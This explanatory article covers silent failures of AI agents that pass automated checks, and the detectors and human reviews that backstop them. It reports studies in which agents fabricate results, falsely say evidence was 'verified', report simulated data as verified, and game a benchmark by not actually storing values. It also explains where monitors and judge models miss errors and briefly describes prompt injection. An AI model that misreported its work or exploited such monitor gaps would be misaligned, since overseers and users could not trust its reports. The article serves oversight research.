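# Human review and anomaly detection for AI agent decisions that pass automated checks but are wrong

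## What is a decision that passes every check and is still wrong?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, change a file, send a message or pay a bill. Before such an action takes effect, it normally has to pass automated validation, which means every machine check on the agent's output, from format rules to checks on meaning. A semantically wrong decision passes all these checks but does not fit the facts, the instruction or its purpose. Statistical detection of unusual behaviour and review by a person can still stop it. Both are backstops, meaning they act on decisions that have already passed automated validation.

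Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company orders a set of pumps and signs for the delivery, but a week later the warehouse finds them faulty and sends them back. The agent then pays the supplier's $20,000 invoice in full. The payment passes the automated checks because the supplier exists, the amount is within the agent's limit and the invoice has the right format, but the company has paid for pumps it no longer has.

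### What each layer of validation can establish

The format check comes first and confirms that the required fields are present, the amount is a number and the supplier code fits its pattern. Passing means the payment system can process the instruction, but the check doesn't test whether it should. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends strict typing and bounds for everything an agent sends to a tool, but notes that a call can pass its type checks and still violate the purpose of the task. The paper's example is an email whose fields are all valid but whose body contains customer data from a different job.

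Permissions come next. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) distinguishes whether a role may use a tool at all from which records it may access with that tool. A store manager, for instance, may search support tickets, but only those of one store. The agent in the example may issue payments, up to its limit, to this company's suppliers. The payment for the pumps is therefore authorised, and would be even if the pumps were still on the shelf.

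Business rules come closer to checking the facts. The classic example in accounts payable is the three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the receiving report and the invoice. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, describes a match in which the item, quantity, quality and unit price must agree across the documents. Companies can loosen this match. Microsoft's *Examples* of matching policies include a two-way match, which leaves out the receiving report, and a 10% tolerance on price totals. The Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules* do not require a recorded receipt for services, and rely on the programme office's approval of the invoice to confirm that somebody did the work.

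Even the strict version, which matches order, receipt and invoice, passes the invoice for the pumps. The receiving report was accurate on the day the warehouse signed it, and a return does not change it. Returned goods are recorded in a debit memo, a separate document that refers back to the original invoice (O'Reilly, *Risks and Controls in the Purchase Return Processes*), and the match does not include that memo. The company should add a rule that looks for debit memos, but it would cover only returns, not the next unforeseen case. Rules also become outdated. In an example from *TRACE*, a paper on diagnosing agent errors, an agent wrongly approved a $45,000 invoice although supplier, order and amount all matched (*TRACE*, 2026). The agent followed a written procedure that treated anything under $50,000 as routine, but current policy required a procurement review above $25,000.

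The last layer is the semantic check, an automated check, often by a second language model, of whether a decision is right in meaning. That model might receive the order, the receipt, the invoice and the agent's stated reason. A pass shows that the decision follows from the material supplied. If the debit memo is stored in another system and isn't supplied, the model can't notice it. Even when the memo is supplied, the model may miss it, and how often that happens has to be measured.

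According to GAO, the official who authorised a US government payment had to determine, among other things, whether the goods "have been received and conform to the requirements", and could be held personally liable for the answer. The automated layers, by contrast, compare records with rules and with other records, so they don't detect that the pumps are in a truck on their way back to the supplier.

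### Why no alarm sounds

The payment for the pumps is a silent failure, meaning that every automated indicator still shows success. A crash would have been easier to deal with because it stops the run and leaves a trace. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a single-author preprint about Wu's own assistant system, makes the same distinction and excludes obvious crashes.

A blocked action is easier still, because the agent can use the error message to correct its next attempt. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates on tool calls. A forbidden call returns an error with the name of the rule and the text of the clause behind it, so the agent can plan again. In a factory example from *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent requests the performance of a station called BOND-1. The gate finds no such station and returns the six valid identifiers, and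 the agent resubmits the call with one of them.

The pump case also involves no attacker. In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out with its user's authority. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation and recommend defences that separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. Those defences would not help with the pumps, because there is no hostile text to filter out. The supplier may have posted its invoice in good faith before the return, and the agent did the job its owner gave it.

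There is no alarm because no check failed. The error can start even earlier, in the data the agent relies on. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response from a software service that is well formed and has a success status code but contains the wrong number. Suppose the agent did look for returns on the pump order and got an empty list. There may have been no returns, or the server may have misunderstood the query. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 deliberately altered calls to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When the service's machine-readable specification stated the constraint that the call broke, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When only the prose documentation stated it, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. Agents noticed 12% of these silent failures and repaired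 none. (Li and Guo are both affiliated with Monid, the company whose software relayed the calls, so an independent repeat would be welcome.) Wrong answers can also occur when no service is faulty. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) points out that a database query can run without errors but group the figures by the wrong key, and the user gets an answer that looks like any other.

This is also why a retry does not help. Software retries when something reports an error, and here nothing did. If the company reran every decision as a precaution, the agent would start from the same three matching documents and most likely reach the same result. Language model output varies from run to run, so a second attempt might differ, but both answers would pass validation and the checks could not show which was right. Once the money has left, a retry pays the supplier twice.

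### Where the two backstops sit

Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that constraints work against failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. This is the case for backstops, though it overstates a little what they can catch. The payment for the pumps may look entirely ordinary to a detector that flags unusual activity, and what a reviewer sees on the page may look fine too. How much either can do depends a good deal on when it acts.

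The company can hold the payment before the money leaves and pass it to a person, which is called escalation. Under mandatory review, the company holds every decision of a certain kind or size, whatever its scores. US agencies traditionally did this for every invoice, in what GAO calls the prepayment examination. A clerk reviewing the pump invoice can call the warehouse and learn a fact that isn't in the records the checks compared. A detector can also trigger escalation before payment. It computes an anomaly score, which measures how far a run departs from recorded normal behaviour, and sends the payment to the clerk if the score is above the review threshold.

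A detector can follow the agent's steps during the run. If the agent normally looks up returns before it pays and this time skipped the lookup, the detector can catch the omission before the payment call. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes this kind of monitoring, which flags anomalies and then either halts the run or escalates to a person. Halting matters because a flag that only the agent reads is a weak safeguard. In the study of silent API failures, agents that received a warning about a suspect result still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, and a short prompt that allowed the reply "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%.

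A person can audit a finished run from its log. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) count this post-hoc auditing as a separate practice of human oversight, alongside real-time monitoring and steering.

Finally, human reviewers and anomaly detectors can both check decisions in batches. One payment for returned goods does not stand out, but forty in a month might shift an average that a detector tracks. Human reviewers can check a sample of the batch. Starting in the 1960s, US agencies examined random samples of small invoices (up to $2,500 in 2000) instead of all of them. GAO notes that reviewers can use a sample to draw conclusions about the unexamined invoices and the procedure that processed them. However, a sample will usually miss any particular bad payment.

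### What a late review can still repair

A review after the event limits the damage only if somebody can still undo the action. Permission to act does not settle that, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, stress. Their preprint sorts agent actions into five classes:

- R0 has no outside effect, and the agent may act alone.
- R1 is fully restorable, so the agent may act and then notify someone.
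- R2 allows compensation at a bounded, knowable cost, and the agent should ask first or stay within a pre-approved budget.
- R3 needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort to recover, so the agent should ask every time.
- R4 is irreversible, and the agent should never take the action autonomously.

The labels are less reliable than they appear. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI help, only 75 of the approved ratings matched the drafts.

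Payments are near the bottom of that list. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that work on shared systems, names executing a payment among the few operations that "admit no reverse at any cost", and Partnership on AI also lists financial transfers as irreversible. The ACH network, which carries ordinary US bank transfers, does allow some reversals. The payer has five banking days after settlement to send one, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), but the receiving bank has no obligation to process it. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists the permitted reasons as a duplicate, a wrong account, a wrong amount or a wrong date, so returned goods don't qualify. The Federal Reserve recognises that instant payments are irrevocable, as Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports. The company therefore has to ask the supplier to refund the money for the pumps.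 On a plain reading, that makes the payment R3, or R2 if the contract guarantees a credit.

The US government long ago wrote this reasoning into its payment rules. In 2000, a procedure called fast pay let agencies pay invoices of up to $25,000 before verifying receipt, provided the supplier had a good record and had agreed in advance to repair, replace or correct whatever fell short. Late review was acceptable because the agency had already arranged the remedy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents by requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

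Delay also makes undoing a decision riskier. In Waghmare and Sufi's small experiments with files, restoring a saved copy after an agent's edit worked perfectly if nobody else had edited the file in the meantime. If somebody had, restoring the copy erased that person's work in all eight trials.

### Counting what a backstop catches

The invented company makes 10,000 supplier payments a month, of which 200 are large. After all the automated checks, 1% of the payments are still wrong. An error costs the company $20,000 on a large payment and $400 on a small one. Reviewing a payment takes 10 minutes, costs $10 and has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one.

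If the 1% applies equally to both sizes, 2 large payments and 98 small ones go wrong each month, costing the company $79,200 in total. The 2 large ones account for just over half of that. Reviewing everything before payment would take about 1,667 hours and cost $100,000, but would prevent only $39,600 in losses. So the company has to choose which payments a person reads, and it needs a way to tell whether it is choosing well.

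Suppose it tries a detector, with results invented for this table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong payments | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct payments | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all payments that are wrong, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of wrong payments that the detector flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct payments that it flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are wrong, 60 of 555, or about 11%.

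At a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly eight of every nine flags are false. Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is more than all the wrong payments combined. If 10% of payments were wrong, this detector, with its catch rate and false-alarm rate unchanged, would have a precision of 57%.

Accuracy, the share of all payments sorted correctly, is very misleading here. This detector sorts 94.65% of payments correctly, but one that never flags anything gets 99% and stops no errors. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes a set of 60 supplier invoices, scores accuracy but gives equal weight to the catch rate (called "flag recall"), because a missed error is the costly mistake in accounts payable.

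A flagged payment still goes out unless someone stops it. If the company sends all 555 flagged payments to a reviewer before the money leaves, the review takes 92.5 hours and costs $5,550. The reviewer catches half of the 60 wrong payments among them. Together, the detector and the reviewer catch 30 of the 100 wrong payments, or 30%, and the other 70 go out.

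## Why do automated checks on meaning miss such decisions?

The 100 wrong payments a month in the example are the ones left after a semantic check. Suppose the agent makes 500 wrong payments a month, and the check is a second language model that reads each payment with its documents. Even a good checker that catches 80% of the wrong payments would miss the other 100.

An automated check on meaning can miss a wrong decision because its rule omits something that matters, or because it reads the same corrupted record as the agent. The false value may also look normal. If the check uses a model, that model may make the same mistakes as the agent's. Sometimes a check has stopped running but still reports success.

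### The rule omits what matters

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent asked to speed one up produced a version that was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but did not store the values. The benchmark generated its test data by a predictable procedure, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated each value when a test read it. Nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its clients give it. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, who discuss the case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), admit that they wouldn't have thought to write it down either.

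One argument is that no one can generally certify a set of requirements as complete. People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they discover some of their wishes only when a system does something unexpected. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only after an agent has issued one. Closed tasks are an exception. For example, someone specifying a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state the correct output for every possible input. Supplier payments are not a closed task, because new kinds of dispute, credit and return keep turning up.

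Sometimes the rule exists only in prose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents that handle airline bookings in a customer-service benchmark. The model has to read the airline's policy in a document, while the booking tool accepts any well-formed call, including one that cancels a non-refundable reservation. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error. Moving such rules into code helps if someone can state them exactly.

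A check may also test less than its name implies. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash received conflicting evidence and should have declined to report verified findings. Instead, it called a tool named "verify_wellness_evidence", which does not test whether the recorded locations are physically plausible, and then reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

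The best measurement of how much automated tests can miss comes from software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the automated tests. The estimate adjusts for noise in the reviews, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which their projects had already merged. Some rejections were about style rather than meaning, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so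 the share may be lower today.

### The checker reads the same corrupted input

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) placed a small program between an agent and its data tools. The program altered the tools' results but not the underlying table. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer was Store B, with $450,000, but the altered result showed Store A with the same amount. This answer passes a check that the revenue is positive and within the usual range, because only the store is wrong.

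Tao and Yin tested a GPT model on 118 tasks across three agent frameworks. It solved 92–99% of the tasks when the results it received were clean, but its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when a program corrupted them. If the program altered only the first result, an ordinary second attempt helped because the agent could then read the clean table. If the program kept altering later results, agents checked their answer and still adopted the wrong one. The tables were tiny, with at most a dozen rows for the numerical tasks, so the exact rates don't carry over to a company's records.

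The payment for the returned pumps is a persistent error, because every new reading starts from the same three documents. Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra reviewers who work from the same material may examine it more thoroughly but add no evidence that it is right. One checker that looks up current stock in the warehouse system would help the company more than five that reread the invoice.

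### The false value is plausible

An agent has to add up the revenue in a data file. The read operation stops halfway without an error, so the agent adds up only half of the rows. It reports $32,000, which looks plausible, but the correct total is $48,750.

This example comes from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, who ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with deliberately introduced faults. Overall, 17% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer, but the rate varied widely with the type of fault. It was 38% when a tool returned partial data and 15% when the operating system refused access to a file. In 78% of the runs with refused access, the agent reported that it had no result. A refusal is hard to mistake for data, whereas agents mostly accepted partial or garbled data. In 91% of the runs where such a fault occurred, they repeated the faulty call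 at most once.

A checking model faces the same difficulty. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that asked a stronger language model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then moved most of the final check into ordinary code, which tests whether the values in the answer appear in any tool output and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. With this version of the monitor, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. However, recalculating the total from the same half of the rows would still give $32,000.

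Results for other judging models are mixed. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model that judged only the outcome of a run flagged 45% of the silent faults, but also 33% of the runs with no fault. When instructed to check every step, the same model caught 77% of the silent faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. It caught every silent fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged, but only 18% of those that changed it, which were the most harmful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test by Advani of five judging models, each with five prompting strategies, on runs that falsely appeared successful. No combination scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

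An agent may also notice something odd about a result and still use it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports on 14 models that received plausible but false results from their tools. They adopted 68% of the false web search results. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned a result and stated the correct answer, but still passed the false one on to the user, usually without a warning.

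### The checking model shares the agent's mistakes

If the agent's model misreads a clause in a contract, another language model may misread it the same way. Several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly on exam-style questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones, even when their companies and designs differed. This affects checking because a model that graded another marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

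Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that judging models favour models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which needs no judge, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

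Newer models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

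The paper converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. Five smaller, freely downloadable models, each run with two different prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.206, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because different judges are useful only if they are also good. Adding the five smaller models, with one prompt each, to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but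 the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did best.

Adding a second judge of a different type may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialised decision model, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper does not establish the cause, and some of the shared "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human graders.

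In the payments example, the first checker has caught 400 of the 500 wrong payments and missed 100. The company now adds a second model that would also catch 80% if it worked alone. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, it catches 80 of the remaining 100 and leaves 20. If it also misses 90 of those 100, it catches only 10. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because in both cases each model catches 400 of the 500.

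The measured correlation of 0.56 lies between these cases. If two checkers each miss a share p of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the second one repeats a share p + ρ × (1 − p) of what the first one missed. With p at 20%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Share of misses repeated | Extra payments caught | Wrong payments left |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
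| 0.56 | 65% | 35 | 65 |
| 0.875 | 90% | 10 | 90 |

The middle row is only an illustration, since Hossain and colleagues measured preferences between pairs of answers, and nobody has shown that payment checks behave the same way. The 100 wrong payments cost the company $79,200 a month. If the remaining errors keep the same mix of large and small payments, an independent second checker would reduce this to $15,840, while the one that repeats 90% of the misses would reduce it to only $71,280. A company that treats the two checkers as independent would therefore expect to lose $15,840 a month but might lose $71,280.

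### The check has stopped running

Wu's assistant system includes a program that runs hundreds of automated checks every day. The program looked for each check's code in a particular field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program found nothing and ran an empty instruction. Because an empty instruction never fails, all 67 checks reported success for months.

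Wu tests new checks by deliberately breaking the rule they protect, and discovered this problem when one check did not fail. Reading the results would not have revealed it. In an earlier incident, the program that summarised the results counted checks marked "fail" but not those marked "error", so it left out checks that had crashed and listed all rules as holding.

Unlike the other causes, a check that has stopped working can miss a wrong decision no matter how easy it was to judge. It would even pass a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist.

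### Twenty-two incidents in one system

These two failures come from the most detailed record so far of silent failures in daily use. Wu documented 22 incidents between April and early June 2026 in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. Most of the incidents triggered no alarm from either. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, typically because a digest looked shallow or a message never came.

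In one incident, a single malformed character made a request fail. A logging function wrote the error message into the data channel, and the message ended up in a cache of findings that the system was collecting from the notes in its knowledge base. The next language model in the chain was instructed to look for patterns across these findings. It found several lines about errors and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine report. There was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and every component had worked as designed. The main fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel.

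The 60-day failure shows that a checker can miss a fault when it runs under the same restrictions as the system it examines. Backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied disk access to scheduled jobs. The diagnostic tools were also denied access and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu discarded six explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log.

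Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing rules could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases, no rule covered that kind of problem. Rules added afterwards would have at least half-blocked a repeat in 13 of the 15. This supports the argument that rules work against known failures, though the person who wrote the rules also graded them.

The study has serious limits. It covers one system on one computer. Wu, who ran the system, classified the incidents with an AI model that helped build and run it and draft the paper, and no independent person repeated the classification. The record contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so it omits any that stayed hidden past the end of the study, and the longest-hidden failures may have lasted more than 60 days. It also excludes errors the unit tests caught, since those never became silent incidents, which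 partly explains why the tests appear to perform so poorly. The 70% likewise describes how people discovered known failures, not how many they would catch in a given set of output. Wu is also an unusually attentive reader who set aside half an hour a week to review the output.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs from two public collections back to the earliest error that led to each failure. In these runs, teams of agents answered questions or wrote software. In the larger collection, this error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median delay of 67% of the run. By then the agents had often passed the mistake to one another and built on it.

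The most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%). In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as the result of a lookup it never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

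An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31%. There was some kind of response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the agents soon repeated the same loop. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, it would have returned the agents to a plan or instructions that were already wrong.

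The study doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because its collections contain only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction, corrected the error and finished the job would not be in the sample, so it is unsurprising that no response in it succeeded. A language model did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare the model's choice of starting point with existing human labels for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs that had such labels. Not all the failures were silent, since 23 runs ended without an answer to the task.

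Most of the runs contained contrary evidence, which is a more useful finding because it suggests what a semantic check should read. According to the annotating model's labels, an independent checker with access to the unused evidence could have found the problem in 74% of the runs. Nobody has rerun the agents with such a checker to see whether it would have stopped them.

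## Can an anomaly detector spot one bad run?

An anomaly detector tests whether the run behind a decision resembles earlier runs that went well, whereas a semantic check tests whether the decision itself is right. The detector can therefore catch errors that nobody foresaw or wrote a rule for, but only if they change something in the record of the run.

A detector can flag a run in which the payments agent skips its usual search for returns. But if the agent does search and a faulty server sends back an empty list, the run looks just like hundreds of correct ones, because most searches for returns find nothing.

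### From a log to an anomaly score

The company starts by logging healthy runs. For each step, it records which tool the agent called, what the tool returned, whether there was an error, how long the step took and how much text the agent produced. Some systems also record the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words. Software then converts each step into a list of numbers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses 43 to 60 numbers per step, 32 of which summarise the text.

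Next, the company fits a model of normal behaviour to the healthy runs. In the simplest design, this is just the average and standard deviation of each number. The more standard deviations a new step lies from the averages, the higher it scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* scores steps this way, but its numbers are activations, the thousands of internal values that a language model computes before it acts. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read those.

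Dubey's main design instead uses a small network to predict the numbers for the next step from the steps so far. The score is the size of the prediction error. Because the prediction takes the order of steps into account, a payment made straight after opening the invoice can score as unusual, even though payments are ordinary for this agent.

Agents vary from run to run, so one slightly odd step means little. Several in a row mean more, even if each would pass on its own. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

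S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ), starting from S_0 = 0

Here S_t is the sum after step t, and z_t is that step's score, rescaled so that healthy steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The constant κ (kappa) is an allowance subtracted at every step, which pulls the sum back towards zero while the run behaves normally.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 3. If every step scores 1.2, the sum goes 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, and the alarm sounds at the fifth step, although no single score is close to 3. If only the first step scores 1.2 and the rest score 0, the sum goes 0.7, 0.2, 0, and the first step's deviation no longer affects it.

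Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the actions, and compares the largest with the threshold. A single average over all the numbers would dilute a deviation that affects only a few of them.

### Setting the alarm

The threshold also comes from healthy runs:

θ = the (1 − β) quantile of the highest scores of the healthy runs

β is the false-alarm rate that the company is willing to accept. Suppose it accepts 2% and has set aside 500 healthy runs that it did not use to fit the model. It notes the highest score that each run reached at any step and places the threshold θ (theta) so that 10 of the 500 runs exceed it. The highest score matters because a run with 20 steps has 20 chances to trigger an alarm. A threshold that only 2% of individual steps exceed would flag far more than 2% of runs.

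*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) explains the theory behind such thresholds, known as conformal anomaly detection. If new healthy runs come from the same distribution as the ones set aside, the probability of a false alarm cannot exceed the chosen level. *GridAnchor* (2026), which applies the method to claims made by agents in power grids, states the condition as exchangeability, meaning that the runs would be equally likely in any order. The lowest false-alarm rate that the method can guarantee depends on how many runs the company sets aside. With 49 runs, a new run that scores above all of them ranks first out of 50, so the lowest rate is 2%.

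The calculation uses no wrong payments, so the company sets the false-alarm rate in advance but learns the catch rate only by testing the detector on known errors.

The "healthy" runs are also only presumed to be healthy. In the payments example, 1% of payments are wrong after all checks, so about 5 of the 500 runs probably ended in an error that nobody noticed. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such errors by mixing failed runs into a set of 21 successful ones. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 30% failures in the mix, their activation detector stayed at about 0.85, while one based on the wording of the run fell from 0.86 to 0.75. A few errors therefore seem tolerable, but an error that the agent makes routinely is a bigger problem,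 because the runs containing it help define what is normal.

### What Dubey's monitor caught

Dubey has published the most detailed test of such a monitor so far. It covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with agents built on three frameworks. It is a single-author preprint, and most of the runs used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), though some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. To create failures with a known starting point, Dubey introduced faults into runs. The catch rates varied widely between datasets:

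| Fault | Share of runs caught |
|---|---:|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| Agent drifts away from its goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

An agent that receives the wrong document carries on as usual, unlike one stuck in a loop. Dubey later added numbers that describe the content of tool results, such as whether a result resembles the query. This raised the catch rate from 27% to 58% across 313 runs with corrupted content, but it did not help where the corruption left the recorded text unchanged. Dubey concedes that a wrong but plausible number can't be detected from this kind of record without an outside reference, and the invoice for the pumps is an example.

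The monitor also needs time after an error to detect it. Dubey tried it on AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,882 runs that another group had built. The AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but with the alarm set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging one run in twenty at random. In 61% of the failed runs, the run ended within three steps of the error, so the sum had little time to build up. The monitor caught about half of the failures that continued for at least nine steps, but only 7% of all failures continued that long. If an agent overlooks a return and pays at the next step, the monitor has almost no time to detect the error.

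On ATBench, another outside benchmark, the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 50.8% of those in which the agent took an action with more privileges than it should have, but only 3.8% of those that involved inaccurate information. This comparison is probably the most relevant one for semantically wrong decisions, because paying for the pumps is an ordinary, authorised action and the mistake is in the information behind it.

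Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on a labelled subset of 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44–65%) and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of those with corrupted context, while the monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same dataset. That is a good reason to use both, but the combination may still miss many failures. Dubey designed a scheme that calls the judge only when the monitor's score warrants it. If the judge caught 90% of failures, as Dubey assumed, the scheme would keep 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, with 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, it kept only 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, so a current judge might come closer to the assumed 90%.

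### Failures nobody planted

All the faults in the table above were planted. Dubey also ran agents 30 times without planted faults, at a setting that makes their output more random, and 11 runs failed. In 7 of them, the agent stopped before finishing. In 3 it invented a count, and in 1 it blended retrieved material into an unsupported answer.

The monitor caught 1 of the 3 invented counts. That isn't evidence that it can detect such failures, because it ranked them no better than chance and still raised an alarm on 36% of the healthy runs after Dubey recalibrated it for the more random setting. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call found all 7 unfinished runs, with no false alarms.

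Dubey then planned a larger study of invented facts and set a minimum of 10 cases in advance. The 55 runs produced only 2, so Dubey makes no claim about whether the detector can catch such errors. The evidence on natural errors of this kind is therefore 3 cases, far too few to estimate a catch rate.

A threshold also stops working when the agent changes. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. The guarantee on false alarms no longer held because the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Recalibrating on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Refitting the network takes under two seconds, but the company has no working detector until it collects new healthy runs. Smaller changes may do less harm. When Naagarajan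 and Streif changed only how randomly the agent chose its words, the AUROC of their detector fell from 0.818 to 0.793.

### Recomputing the answer instead

Dubey's best results came from ordinary checks that need no model of normal behaviour. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires.

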